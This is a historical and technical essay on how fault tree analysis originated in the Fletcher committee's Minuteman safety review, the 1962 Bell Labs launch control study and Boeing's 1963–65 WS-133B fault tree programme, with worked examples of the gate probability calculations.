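# The origin of fault tree analysis at Bell Labs and Boeing, 1961–1965

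## Why the Air Force wanted Minuteman's launch control examined

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study whether faults could launch a Minuteman missile by accident.

Engineers call the unwanted event at the head of the diagram the top event. The analyst places the faults that could cause it underneath and joins them with two symbols. An OR gate means that any one of the faults beneath it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a set of training slides (Ericson, 2000), gives everyday examples. A lamp going dark needs an OR gate, because it happens if the bulb fails, the battery fails, a wire breaks or either of two switches opens. A site losing all its power needs an AND gate, because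 it happens only if the ordinary supply, the diesel generator and the backup battery all fail. The analyst then asks what could cause each fault, and continues downwards until the branches end in parts whose behaviour can be measured.

### Fifty silos on one network

Minuteman was the Air Force's new intercontinental ballistic missile, and the programme moved fast. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *America's Strategic Ace in the Hole* (1962), it went from a study in 1955 to a production decision in 1958 and a first successful launch in February 1961. By then the plan was for 600 missiles in squadrons of fifty.

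Officers in five control centres ran a squadron of fifty unmanned silos over buried cables, with ten silos to a centre. Cables also linked each silo to its neighbours, and the equipment in each silo relayed any valid launch order it received. An order entering the network at one point would therefore reach all fifty missiles even after an attack had destroyed many of the links. The designers had included checks to keep false messages from entering or spreading, but if those checks failed, a false order would also reach every missile.

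Around 1,000 wires left each control centre, carrying maintenance tests and status reports as well as firing and safety commands. A committee reviewed this system in the summer of 1961, and its report, the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), likened a squadron to "one big digital computer" operating fifty missiles. The committee knew of no precedent for safety rules on anything so automated, and it thought the problem more severe than with bombers because fifty missiles could be launched at once.

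The Air Force worried that a person might order a launch without authority, and it also worried about inadvertent launch, in which faults ignite the missile's first stage without any order. The fault tree grew out of the attempt to analyse inadvertent launch.

### The Fletcher committee

The Secretary of the Air Force gave the Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group its terms of reference on 26 July 1961, and it reported on 27 September. People usually call it the Fletcher committee, after its chairman, James C. Fletcher of the Space General Corporation. Counting an engineering subcommittee, it had fourteen members, from places such as Harvard, Caltech, the RAND Corporation and the CIA. Three were from Bell Labs: Hendrik Bode and M. P. Wilson on the main committee and J. A. Baird on the subcommittee.

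The committee had four tasks. The first concerned flexibility, meaning the ability to switch targets and to fire fewer than fifty missiles at a time. The other three concerned safety. The committee had to judge Minuteman against the Defense Department's safety directive, number 5030.15 of June 1960, assess whether that directive suited highly automated nuclear weapons, and suggest guidelines for an independent engineering analysis of the launch control system, the equipment that transmits commands between the control centres and the silos, checks them and carries them out.

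The Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division, which ran the Minuteman programme, had more than met the directive's requirements, with a few reservations, including one about fire in a silo. The committee was more critical of the directive itself, explaining in the U.S. Air Force report that its rules applied mainly to the handling of the weapons, and to human errors or at most simple mechanical failures. In Minuteman, a machine had replaced the people whose conduct these rules governed. So many functions shared the same cables in such a complicated network that the committee called the number of possible failure modes almost impossible to analyse.

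The timetable made matters worse. The Air Force was developing Minuteman, preparing it for service and training its crews at the same time, a policy it called concurrency. The directive called for several safety studies, but only one was due more than ninety days before the system went into operation. Ninety days is enough to correct a procedure, but the committee estimated that most of the studies would need about three years' lead to allow changes to the hardware. The Air Force was due to have its first missile ready in July 1962.

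The engineering subcommittee observed that the only effective test of safety from unwanted launch would be to have all 600 missiles standing ready across the north-central United States. In past experience, any major weapon system had a good chance of a major accident, and such accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, when one or more safeguards were out of action. The subcommittee still recommended further trials, and mentioned modelling on a digital computer as one kind of simulation worth trying. It rated the existing design unsatisfactory on accidental launch of a single missile and marginal on accidental launch of a squadron.

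### The trouble with very small probabilities

The Air Force had specified an extremely small probability of such a launch over ten years, and another such figure for a particular piece of equipment. Engineers can't confirm probabilities this small by observation, so they calculate them from the behaviour of parts.

The calculation starts from a part's failure rate, λ, which is its expected number of failures per hour of operation. If the rate stays constant, the chance that the part fails within T hours is 1 − e^(−λT), which is nearly λT when λT is small. Ericson tabulates the case of a part that fails once per million hours. Its chance of failing is about 1 in 1,000 over 1,000 hours and about 1 in 100 over 10,000 hours. Over ten years, or 87,600 hours, a squadron with one such part in each silo, replaced whenever it failed, should expect about four failures, so a design in which the failure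 of this part alone could launch a missile would be unacceptable.

Very small probabilities come from requiring several faults together. Suppose a launch needs four faults, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present. If they are independent, meaning that one fault does not change the chance of another, the chance of all four is their product, 1 in a trillion. If they are not independent, the analyst has to multiply the chance of the first fault by the chance of the second *given* the first, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. For two independent faults at 1 in 1,000 each, the chance of both is 1 in a million. If the first causes the second in half of cases, the chance of both is 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times higher.

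In the U.S. Air Force report, the committee noted that such calculations customarily assume people act independently, that the results depend strongly on this assumption, and that it is wrong for people in similar surroundings. The committee admitted that it had no systematic data and offered only the observation that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. That is thin evidence, but the worry was reasonable for Minuteman. The Air Force relied on a rule of thumb that two people had to act together in almost any operation, and two officers who share a room and a tedious assignment are unlikely to act independently.

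The committee made this point only about people, but it also applies to equipment with shared cables, since one damaged cable can disturb several circuits at once. The committee had not been able to analyse how corrosion or short circuits in the cables might affect the system, and it wanted any study of failure modes to include crosstalk, the leakage of signals from one circuit into another.

The committee's main remedy was a "launch enable system", separate from the command network, that would keep each missile disabled until an order to enable it arrived. In a fault tree, this extra condition for launch is another input to an AND gate. The committee first considered posting officers beside every silo to operate the switch. The Ballistic Systems Division replied that this would double a missile's operating cost over five years, and that precautions elsewhere would slacken if everyone trusted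 the person at the switch. The committee found the second argument questionable, but it settled for switches in the control centres. With that change, the subcommittee raised its rating for accidental launch to satisfactory. The committee conceded that the compromise gave up some independence, because the enabling switches would be in the same room as the launch officers.

Even perfect independence would not have made the specified figures credible. The committee thought it quite likely that the chance of having missed the worst failure mode was much higher than the quoted probability of launch, and it concluded that probabilities so small "have very little meaning". Let p be the calculated probability of launch, q the chance that the analysts have overlooked some serious way for the system to fail, and r the chance that a launch follows if they have. The real probability is then at least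 q × r, whatever the value of p. For example, using invented numbers, if p is one in a billion, q is 1 in 100 and r is 1 in 1,000, the real probability is at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated one.

The committee wrote in the U.S. Air Force report that "statements of the probabilities of accidental launch are statements about what is known," but the uneasiness about safety came from what was not known.

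This is a good argument against trusting the small numbers. It does not show that the true risk was high, because the committee did not estimate q. Calculation is still useful, because if the known faults alone give too high a probability, the design is bad regardless of what the analysts have missed. The committee evidently saw some use in calculation, since it asked for a continuing study of failure modes and more realistic estimates of failure probability. It did not say how to find the failure modes in such a tangled network.

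### From Western Electric to Bell Labs

Before the committee reported, the Ballistic Systems Division had brought in Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of AT&T's Bell System, as an independent organisation to examine how Minuteman might fail, at least electrically and mechanically. The Air Force hoped this work would also resolve the questions about the cables. AT&T had much experience with underground cable, but rarely with cable that had to carry so many different coded signals so reliably over such distances. In the U.S. Air Force report, the committee called Western Electric's group highly competent and recommended that the Air Force's nuclear safety group have such a team working with it continuously.

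The study was finished a year later, under the name of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Boeing, a Minuteman contractor, listed it in the references of its 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* as the *Launch Control Safety Study*, in two volumes, dated 15 September 1962.

It is a fairly safe inference that the Western Electric assignment became the Bell Labs study. The two companies commonly divided military work this way. In the history of its missile-defence projects, Bell Laboratories described itself as responsible for essentially all the research and development under a prime contract held by Western Electric. The title of the 1962 study is also close to the wording of the Fletcher committee's fourth task, an independent analysis of the safety of the launch control system. The committee's three Bell Labs members would have known exactly what it wanted, but it is unclear whether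 any of them worked on the later study. It is still possible that the Air Force gave Bell Labs a separate contract.

### The date and the name

Many accounts date the invention to 1961, including *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* and Ericson, who writes "circa 1961". Others say 1962, including a later Boeing booklet on aircraft design and Signoret (2017) in a French engineering encyclopaedia. Western Electric was at work by September 1961 and the Bell report came out in September 1962, so a writer who dates the method from the start of the study will put it a year earlier than one who dates it from the report. The committee's September 1961 guidelines for the analysis contain nothing resembling a fault tree. Someone at Bell Labs may have drawn one before the end of that year, but the firm date is that of the report.

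It is harder to establish who deserves credit for fault tree analysis. Later literature, including Signoret and *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, a University of Nottingham tutorial, credits H. A. Watson of Bell Labs. Ericson also credits a colleague, A. Mearns. These accounts contain very little about Watson beyond two initials, an employer and the Minuteman project.

The documents closest to the event credit Bell Labs rather than an individual. Boeing, a Minuteman contractor, wrote in its 1963 plan, within a year of the Bell report, that Bell Labs had introduced the concept of fault trees, and it listed the report without an author. The later Boeing booklet also credits the laboratory. Watson does not appear among the Bell Labs members of the Fletcher committee. None of this counts against the attribution to Watson, since companies often issue reports under their own names, and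 he may well have been the inventor. But that attribution rests on later writers, who may agree because they copied one another.

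## The Bell Labs study of 1962 and its first fault trees

Bell Labs engineers explained in their September 1962 report that they wanted a fault tree because they had to judge how well Minuteman's launch control system guarded against inadvertent launch and find the parts whose failure would most increase the probability of such a launch. Boeing reprinted two sections of the report in its 1963 plan, one on drawing fault trees and one on calculating with them.

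### A hot-water tank

The engineers introduced the method using the example of a household gas water heater. A device measures the water's temperature and signals a controller, which shuts the gas valve when the water is hot enough. If the pressure rises too far anyway, a relief valve opens. The top event, F, is the rupture of the tank.

The tank ruptures if the heat stays on and the relief valve fails (A). The heat stays on if the measuring device fails to signal the controller (B), the controller fails to operate the gas valve (C) or the gas valve fails to close (D). An OR gate joins B, C and D because any one of them is enough to keep the heat on. An AND gate joins A to the output of the OR gate because the tank ruptures only if both conditions hold.

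Bell Labs then wrote the tree as a Boolean expression, an algebra in which each event is either true (1) or false (0):

F = A(B + C + D)

The plus sign means OR, and multiplication means AND. To calculate a probability, the analyst multiplies the input probabilities at an AND gate, provided the events are independent. At an OR gate with two inputs, the exact probability is the sum of the two minus their product. Bell Labs left out the product because it is tiny when both probabilities are small. If each of the four faults has a probability of 0.01, the chance that the heat stays on is about 0.03 and the chance of a rupture is about 0.0003.

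The tree is based on the assumption that everything else works. The engineers pointed out that if the check valve or the hot tap failed open, water would escape and the tank would not burst. Leaving out such failures makes the calculated probability of a burst slightly too high, which is safer than making it too low.

They also noted that the faults must overlap in time but need not start together, and that their order matters. If the gas valve sticks while the relief valve still works, the basement floods, and someone presumably turns off the gas and repairs the heater. If the relief valve fails first, nobody notices, because it does nothing in normal use, and the tank stays one fault away from rupture, perhaps for years.

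The shape of each box shows what kind of event it contains. A rectangle holds an event described by its function, such as "heat stays on", which the analyst breaks down further. A circle holds the failure of a specific part, such as a stuck gas valve, and ends the branch. DeLong (1970), in *A Fault Tree Manual*, written to train US Army safety engineers, names two more shapes. A diamond marks an event that the analyst has not broken down, either because information is lacking or because the event matters too little. A house marks an event that normally happens, such as the heater's gas supply being on.

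### The launch tree in outline

The top event of the Minuteman tree was inadvertent launch. Bell Labs distinguished three classes of it by what happened besides the ignition of the first stage:

- In an *in-silo explosion*, the first stage ignites while the silo is still closed.
- In a *short launch*, the silo cover comes off, but at least one other step essential to a proper launch does not happen.
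- In a *critical launch*, every essential step happens, as if someone had ordered the launch.

The tree had three main branches, one for each major part of the equipment. One branch covered the programmer group, which carries out the launch sequence at the silo. Faults there were most likely to cause an in-silo explosion and much less likely to cause a critical launch. Another covered the data processing equipment, which handles incoming commands. Faults there led almost entirely to critical launches, because the rest of the system would be expected to carry out a false command normally once this equipment had accepted it.

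The remaining branch covered the launch enable system, the kind of separate safeguard that the Fletcher committee had recommended. Nearly every route to a launch required its safety switch to be armed. The designers made the switch fail in the armed position so that an enemy could not disable a squadron by damaging the safeguard. Many faults could therefore each arm the switch alone, and the Bell Labs engineers observed that OR gates dominated this branch. Requiring an armed switch at an AND gate reduces the probability of a launch only to the extent that the switch is unlikely to be armed, and the fail-armed design made arming more likely.

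Bell Labs drew supplementary trees for the critical electromechanical devices, the power supply, the accidental formation of command codes in the cables, and the status reporting system. A fault in status reporting cannot ignite anything, but officers in the control centre relied on a light to know when a missile's safety switch had left the safe position. If the reporting circuits failed, the switch could stay armed for a long time without anyone knowing, like the stuck relief valve on the water heater.

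### When the same fault appears twice

A single fault could contribute to several branches of the launch tree, and the engineers used special symbols to link the places where it appeared. Simply multiplying and adding probabilities up the tree gives wrong answers when an event is repeated in this way.

They demonstrated the remedy on a simplified piece of the programmer tree with eight basic events, A to H (the letters have nothing to do with the water heater). Two intermediate events, Y1 and Y2, appear in more than one place:

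Y2 = C + D

Y1 = A + (B + C)(Y2 + E)

Top event = Y1 · [Y1·F(Y1 + Y2) + Y1·G(Y1 + Y2)] · H(Y1 + Y2)

Boolean algebra has two rules that ordinary algebra lacks. An event combined with itself is the same event, so X · X = X. Also, X + XZ = X, because the expression is true whenever X is true, and both terms are false when X is false.

In the expression for Y1, replacing Y2 with C + D turns the product into (B + C)(C + D + E), which multiplies out to BC + BD + BE + C + CD + CE. The term C absorbs every other term containing C, which leaves C + B(D + E), so Y1 = A + C + B(D + E).

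In the top event, Y1(Y1 + Y2) becomes Y1 + Y1·Y2, which is just Y1. The square bracket therefore shrinks to Y1(F + G). The same step removes the sum after H, and the remaining copies of Y1 merge into one:

Top event = H(F + G)[A + C + B(D + E)]

Each basic event now appears once in the expression. The top event requires H, either F or G, and one of the following: A, C, or B together with either D or E. The four smallest combinations that cause it each contain three faults: H, either F or G, and either A or C.

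If each basic event has a probability of 0.01, each three-fault route has a probability of one in a million, and the four together give four in a million. The routes that need four faults add about 1 percent to this.

Calculating the original tree gate by gate, with every input treated as independent, gives 0.02 for Y2, 0.0106 for Y1 and 0.0306 for their sum. The square bracket comes to about 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the H branch to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the bracket, the H branch and Y1 gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is nearly 200,000 times too small.

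The gap comes from counting the probability of Y1 several times. Once Y1 has occurred, it has occurred everywhere it appears in the tree, but gate-by-gate multiplication treats each appearance as an independent event. Similarly, the chance that a coin toss lands heads and that the same toss lands heads is 1/2, but multiplying would give 1/4.

Repeated events can make the answer too high as well as too low. In the section on probability, the Bell Labs engineers gave the example AB + (B + C), which reduces to B + C because B alone is enough. They wrote that the unreduced calculation "differs markedly" from the correct one, but if each event has a probability of 0.01, it gives 0.0201 instead of 0.02, which hardly matters. Boeing later worked out the general pattern. The gate-by-gate figure is either correct or too high when branches that share an event meet at an OR gate, but too low when they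 meet at an AND gate, so the system looks safer than it is.

Boeing's analysis also exposed a risk in one of Bell Labs' shortcuts. To keep the trees manageable, the engineers dropped any input to an OR gate that was much less likely than the other inputs. This is safe if the event appears nowhere else in the tree, but it can cause errors if the event is repeated. For example, in the expression (A + B) · AC, suppose A has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and B and C each have a probability of 1 in 100. The expression correctly reduces to AC, with a probability of 1 in a million. An analyst who drops A from the OR gate because B is a hundred times more likely gets B · AC, with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Bell Labs had allowed the shortcut only where an event was negligible in its context, but an analyst looking at one gate at a time could easily miss that context.

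The reduction also works only on repetitions that the analyst has drawn. Bell Labs wrote that all the events in the Boolean version could be regarded as independent. This is true of one relay that appears in two branches, because the algebra merges the two appearances, but not of two circuits that fail because of damage to one cable, unless the analyst has put the damaged cable on the tree as a separate event. The Fletcher committee's worry about assumed independence therefore still applied to any shared cause that the analysts had overlooked.

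Repeated events are still the main difficulty in calculating with fault trees. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the fast gate-by-gate method is reliable only when branches share no events. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is quick for every large tree. The standard approach now is to convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a chart that branches on whether each event is true or false, one event at a time. This can be extremely slow in the worst case but is usually fast in practice.

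### What detection is worth

The hot-water example suggested that the danger of a fault depends on how long it lasts. The Bell Labs engineers worked out this dependence for two independent faults, A and B, that together cause an unwanted event. The faults have constant failure rates λ_A and λ_B, and the system runs for a period T.

If nobody can detect either fault, each one persists once it has occurred. The probability that both exist at time T is then about λ_A·λ_B·T², if each fault's probability is small.

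Now suppose that an alarm reveals A the moment it occurs and someone corrects it at once, while B stays hidden. The unwanted event then happens only if B occurs first, because otherwise A is corrected before B occurs. Over a period in which both faults are rare, the two orders are about equally likely, so detecting A instantly halves the probability of the unwanted event.

Real systems often rely on periodic tests instead. Suppose technicians check A once, halfway through the period, and repair it if they find it broken. If A and B both fail during the period, each failure is about equally likely to occur in either half, which gives four equally likely cases. The check helps only when A fails in the first half and B in the second, because A is then repaired before B fails. In the other three cases, A and B are broken at the same time, so one check cuts the probability of this overlap by 25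 percent.

More generally, if the checks divide the period into n equal intervals, the probability is approximately

λ_A·λ_B·T² · (n + 1)/(2n)

Nine checks divide the period into ten intervals and cut the probability by 45 percent. More checks can never cut it by more than 50 percent, because B may already be present when A occurs. The engineers mentioned that the formula could apply to daily and monthly tests. Over ten years, monthly checks of one device would cut the probability by 49.6 percent, so daily checks would add almost nothing.

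Checking both devices would reduce the probability much more. Nine checks on each, at the same times, would cut it by about 90 percent, because the faults could coexist only if they occurred in the same tenth of the period. Bell Labs did not include this case, but Boeing's later gate formulas allowed each fault its own duration.

The engineers were surprised that it makes no difference which of the two devices the technicians check, since most people would expect to gain more by checking the less reliable one. Swapping λ_A and λ_B changes neither the approximate formula nor the exact one. A fault in the more reliable device is rarer but, if it stays undiscovered, more likely to coincide with a fault in the other device, and the two effects cancel. The engineers thought this might have significant implications for maintenance, since a crew could choose whichever device was easier to test.

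This calculation assumes that checks are perfect and harmless. The Fletcher committee's remark about accidents during tests suggests that testing carries its own risk. If so, a daily test that adds almost no protection could do more harm than good.

### How far to trust the numbers

Bell Labs tried to make very small probabilities easier to grasp. In one calculation, its engineers assumed that a stream of random ones and zeros ran through the system continuously, and estimated how often it would form a particular 56-digit code by chance. For ten silos over ten years, the probability was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, which they restated as one such code in about 200,000 years. The restated figure is no more reliable than the original. The engineers called the random stream an artificial invention for estimating a bound on the system's performance.

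According to DeLong, the study came too late to change the design of the first Minuteman, which was already in production. He says its results were so close to observed data that designers used the method on Minuteman II, but he does not specify the data. Nobody could have observed a launch probability this small, so the agreement was probably with the failure rates of parts or circuits. If so, it would support the tree's inputs but not show that the tree was complete.

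The Bell Labs engineers claimed less for their results, and they listed their simplifications in the probability section that Boeing reprinted. Their failure model left out early failures of defective new parts and the wearing out of old ones. In places they may have added the probabilities of overlapping events. They warned that even a poor analysis produces definite numbers, so people tend to trust the numbers, "forgetting their shaky foundations". Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) likewise warn in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that a decision based on a grossly mistaken model will be grossly mistaken too.

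The Bell Labs engineers wrote that their figures were "not sacred" and not necessarily accurate even to the two significant figures they printed. They still considered the figures useful for "pinpointing critical areas". This more modest use is easier to defend, because if one branch contributes a hundred times as much to the probability of launch as another, a twofold error in either will not change which one the designers should fix first.

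## Boeing turns the method into a contract programme

The Air Force required fault trees in its contract with Boeing for the next version of Minuteman. The contract began as a letter dated 7 January 1963, according to Boeing's *WS-133B Master Technical Data Index* (1963), a catalogue of the documents that Boeing had to deliver to the Air Force. Bell Labs had finished its report less than four months earlier.

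The new version was Minuteman II, which the Air Force called WS-133B. Bell Labs had studied its predecessor, WS-133A. According to the National Park Service, Minuteman II had a longer range, a greater payload, more flexible targeting and better accuracy. University of Arkansas Press' *Wing I and 564 SMS Malmstrom AFB, MT, Chronology 1959-2014* (2016) links the two names. In July 1964 the Air Force announced fifty Minuteman II missiles for Malmstrom, its base in Montana, and in February 1965 the builder Morrison Knudsen won the contract for the "WS-133B sites" there. The analysts therefore had two years before construction at Malmstrom, whereas the Bell Labs study had come too late to change the first Minuteman.

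Boeing set up its fault tree programme to calculate the probabilities of inadvertent and faulty launches, identify the failures that contributed too much to them, and recommend corrections. A faulty launch is an authorised launch in which a malfunction sends an armed warhead outside the specified area.

The Bell Labs engineers had valued their figures mainly for locating weak points. Boeing's programme kept that use but also had to produce a probability to compare with a target. Boeing called this probability the safety constant and defined it as the chance of a particular unwanted event over a stated period, so a higher constant means a less safe system.

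Boeing also narrowed the top event. It counted a first-stage ignition as an inadvertent launch only if the silo cover had opened, whereas Bell Labs had included explosions inside a closed silo, so a Boeing figure for inadvertent launch would not be directly comparable with a Bell Labs one.

### David Haasl's part

Ericson writes that in 1963 David Haasl of Boeing recognised fault trees as a significant tool for system safety. Ericson dates their first major use to 1964, when Boeing began applying them to "the entire Minuteman system".

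The plan fits both dates. Boeing based part of the schedule on another contractor's letter of 11 June 1963 about the fault tree programme, so the work involved several companies by then. Some pages are on a company form dated March 1964, so Boeing was still revising the plan in that month or later. The plan covers only WS-133B, though, so "entire" either refers to all the equipment in that version or includes work Boeing did under other arrangements.

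Haasl's part is harder to confirm. Boeing did not explain in the plan how it came to adopt the method. If the contract called for fault trees from the start, the Air Force had decided to require them by the first week of the year in which Ericson places Haasl's insight. Haasl may have argued for the method before then, or he may have seen wider uses for something Boeing already had to do.

Haasl was certainly a fault tree specialist. Recht (1974), in *Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, lists a paper by him on advanced concepts in the method and gives his affiliation as Boeing in Seattle. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, he helped teach its staff and contractors a course on system safety and reliability from 1975. This makes Ericson's account plausible, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom in 1963.

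### Seven companies and one tree

Seven companies took part: Aerojet General, Autonetics, AVCO, Boeing, Hercules, Sylvania and Thiokol. Each analysed the equipment it supplied and sent its trees, calculations and supporting data to Boeing. Boeing checked that the pieces were compatible, combined them into trees for the whole weapon system and submitted the results to the Air Force every quarter.

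Boeing needed an agreed way of getting data from the other companies because they were not simply its subcontractors. Sylvania Electronic Systems, for example, had its own Air Force contract, under which it produced *Ground Electronics System for WS-133B (Minuteman) Facilities Design Criteria* (1963). The companies' representatives met every month, normally on the third Tuesday, and on the day before the submission meeting in months when a quarterly submission was due. Boeing kept a log of the data each company had to supply, with a due date for each item, and asked for representatives who knew the fault tree work and could commit to those dates.

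Any contractor could recommend a design change, but the Air Force made the decision. Boeing later wrote in *Fault Tree for Safety*, a booklet about aircraft design, that fault trees had helped Minuteman's designers eliminate or control many hazards before accidents occurred. The company gave no examples there and was promoting the method, so the claim is weak evidence of how much the trees changed the design.

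Besides analysing missiles standing ready in their silos, the contractors had to produce separate analyses of the system during tests and calibration, of the equipment used to assemble and check it, and of the equipment used to maintain it. The analysts had to ask whether a failure in test equipment could leave the missile unsafe after the test. This wider scope was sensible because the Fletcher committee had observed that weapon accidents happened most often during tests and exercises.

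Splitting a tree between companies makes it easy to miss combinations of faults that cross the boundaries. Boeing illustrated one way to avoid this with a sample tree for inadvertent launch. One branch covered a false start of the final launch sequence, which would then run to completion by itself. Another covered random failures that produced the launch events directly, without the sequence. A third covered mixtures of the two, in which the sequence started partway through and random failures had already produced the events of the skipped steps. Analysts could then study each part separately "prior to tangling with the maze of total interactions".

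This arrangement only postpones the difficulty. Someone still has to fill in the branch for mixtures, and that person needs to understand several companies' equipment.

### What the ground rules left out

Boeing laid down common assumptions for the seven sets of analysts, who could easily have made different ones. The starting point was "the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated". A fault tree built this way can still expose a weak design, such as one in which a single stuck relay could launch a missile. But the analysts had to assume that undamaged equipment does what its designers intended. The tree would therefore not show a design error that could cause a launch while every part was working, or two wires that an installer had swapped.

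Boeing defined a fault as a malfunction within the system from any cause "excluding human intervention". This left out both an officer who turns the wrong switch and one who deliberately tries to launch a missile. The programme included maintenance procedures, so the trees covered some human work, but they did not cover human error in general. In its later aircraft booklet, Boeing told analysts to consider both deliberate and inadvertent human error, and recommended flight simulators as a source of data.

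The contractors also had to assume that failures occurred at random. For electronic parts, Boeing told them to use a constant three-year failure rate for the full ten years unless they had contrary information. This simplifies the calculation but underestimates failures if parts begin to wear out after the third year.

Some parts wear out, and their lifetimes follow a bell curve. Boeing converted this curve to a constant failure rate. The analyst calculated the chance of failure between installation and three standard deviations before the average lifetime, then divided it by the length of that period. The rate applied beyond that period only if maintenance restored the part to its original condition at least once per period.

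If a part lasts 10,000 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 hours, the period is 7,000 hours, the chance of failure within it is about 0.00135, and the constant rate is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Boeing justified the method by saying that the curve is relatively flat over this period. The curve is low there, but nearly 98 percent of the failures before 7,000 hours in this example come in the last 1,000. The average rate is still right for one part over many maintenance cycles. But if a launch requires two such parts to fail, and technicians installed both on the same day, the failures will cluster at the end of each cycle, and a calculation with constant rates will understate the chance that they coincide.

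One rule addressed the Fletcher committee's concern about crosstalk in the cables by requiring the contractors to use figures for noise and crosstalk both in normal conditions and after cable failures. Another rule erred on the side of caution, as Bell Labs had with its water heater, by having analysts assume that any equipment needed to pass a fault along was working, even though its failure might have blocked the launch.

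### Faults that someone repairs

Bell Labs had calculated the effect of detecting and repairing one of two faults. Boeing needed a method for large trees in which many faults had different repair times, so it gave each fault a failure rate, λ, and an effective duration, τ, the time from when the fault occurs until someone repairs it or makes it harmless.

The ground rules fixed the durations according to how the fault would come to light:

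- A fault that normal maintenance detects and repairs lasts 48 hours.
- A fault whose detection shuts down the subsystem lasts until the shutdown.
- A fault that only a periodic test can reveal lasts for the whole interval between tests, plus either 48 hours or the time to shutdown.
- A fault that the monitoring system cannot detect lasts for the maintenance period specified for that equipment.

The rule for periodic tests is cautious, because a fault that occurs at a random moment waits, on average, only half the interval for the next test. The 48-hour rule has no such margin, because it is an assumption about how quickly crews work. If they usually took four days, the calculated risk would be too low.

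The formula for an AND gate adds the rates of the two ways in which two faults can come to exist together. Either fault 1 occurs while fault 2 is present, or fault 2 occurs while fault 1 is present. Fault 1 occurs at the rate λ₁. At that moment, fault 2 is present if it occurred within the previous τ₂ hours, which has a probability of about λ₂τ₂ when that product is small. The rate is therefore about λ₁λ₂τ₂ for the first case and, by the same reasoning, λ₁λ₂τ₁ for the second, and their sum is λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂).

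At an OR gate, the rates simply add. To carry the calculation up to the next gate, the analyst also needs to know how long the combined condition lasts. Boeing gave formulas for both numbers:

| Gate | Output rate | Output duration |
|---|---|---|
| AND | λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂) | τ₁τ₂ / (τ₁ + τ₂) |
| OR | λ₁ + λ₂ | (λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂) |

The duration after an OR gate is an average of the input durations, weighted towards the more frequent fault. After an AND gate, the duration is shorter than that of either input, because the condition ends as soon as someone repairs one of the faults. If both faults last 48 hours, for example, they overlap for 24 hours on average.

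Boeing proved that applying these formulas gate by gate gives the correct rate at the top of the tree. The proof assumes constant failure rates, fixed durations, and a tree in which the order of the faults makes no difference. The approximations also require each λτ to be small.

The method does not suit a missile in flight, because nobody can repair it there. Boeing therefore used ordinary probabilities per launch for faulty launches. It treated short tests the same way, multiplying a probability per test by the number of tests.

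### From one missile to a squadron

The trees described faults affecting one missile. To get the safety constant for a squadron of 50 missiles, the analyst multiplied the rate at the top of the tree (λ) by 50 and by the system's life in hours (T). The exact formula is 1 − e^(−50λT), which is nearly 50λT when 50λT is small.

As an illustration, with invented failure rates, suppose a launch needs two faults and each occurs once per ten million hours, so both rates are 10⁻⁷ per hour. Maintenance crews find and repair one fault within 48 hours, but the other stays hidden for 4,380 hours, or half a year. The rate for one missile is

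10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ × (48 + 4,380) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

Over ten years, or 87,600 hours, the figure for fifty missiles is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000. If crews found and repaired both faults within 48 hours, it would fall to about 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 240,000. The parts are equally reliable in both cases, so the 46-fold difference comes entirely from finding the hidden fault sooner.

If both faults stayed hidden for half a year, the figure would be about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴. Repairing only one of them quickly halves the risk, which matches the limit Bell Labs had found. To reduce the risk further, a designer has to shorten the longer duration as well, perhaps by adding an alarm, which may be easier than making a part 46 times more reliable.

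Multiplying by 50 gives a single number, which cannot show whether the accidental launch of one missile or of a whole squadron is more likely. The Fletcher committee had rated the two separately. Suppose one false command could launch all fifty missiles. The fault behind it would appear in the tree for each missile, so the multiplication would count it fifty times and overstate the chance of any launch. But the safety constant would be the same as if fifty unrelated faults could each launch one missile.

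### Which way the error goes

Like ordinary gate-by-gate multiplication, the gate formulas treat every input as independent. They therefore give wrong results when the same fault appears in several branches, which was likely when seven companies were drawing trees for connected equipment. Boeing proved the direction of the error so that analysts would know when it was dangerous.

The proof starts by writing each branch as a list of chains joined by OR, where a chain is a set of faults that must all occur. Suppose two branches containing fault A meet at an OR gate. The gate calculation adds the probabilities of the chains in both branches. If A alone is enough to trigger one branch, any chain in the other branch that contains A is redundant, but the calculation still adds its probability, so the result is too high. If no chain is redundant, the result is correct, provided the probabilities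 are small enough to add.

At an AND gate, the calculation multiplies a chain from one branch by a chain from the other. If both chains contain A, the calculation multiplies by A's probability twice. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, that part of the result is 10,000 times too small. Boeing called this error "unconservative".

Boeing offered two remedies. The more accurate one is to write the branches as a Boolean expression, simplify it as Bell Labs had done, and apply the gate formulas to the result. The analyst needs to do this only up to the gate where the branches meet, which saves much algebra in a large tree.

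The quicker remedy is to keep the real probability for one appearance of the repeated fault and set the others to 1, treating the fault as certain there. This never underestimates the result but can greatly overestimate it. Boeing advised analysts to make the substitution at OR gates first when they had a choice.

The expression (A + B) · AC, which reduces to AC, shows why. If A again has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and B and C each have 1 in 100, the correct answer is 1 in a million. Setting A to 1 at the OR gate makes the bracket 1 and leaves AC, which is correct. Setting A to 1 in the other branch instead leaves (A + B) · C, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

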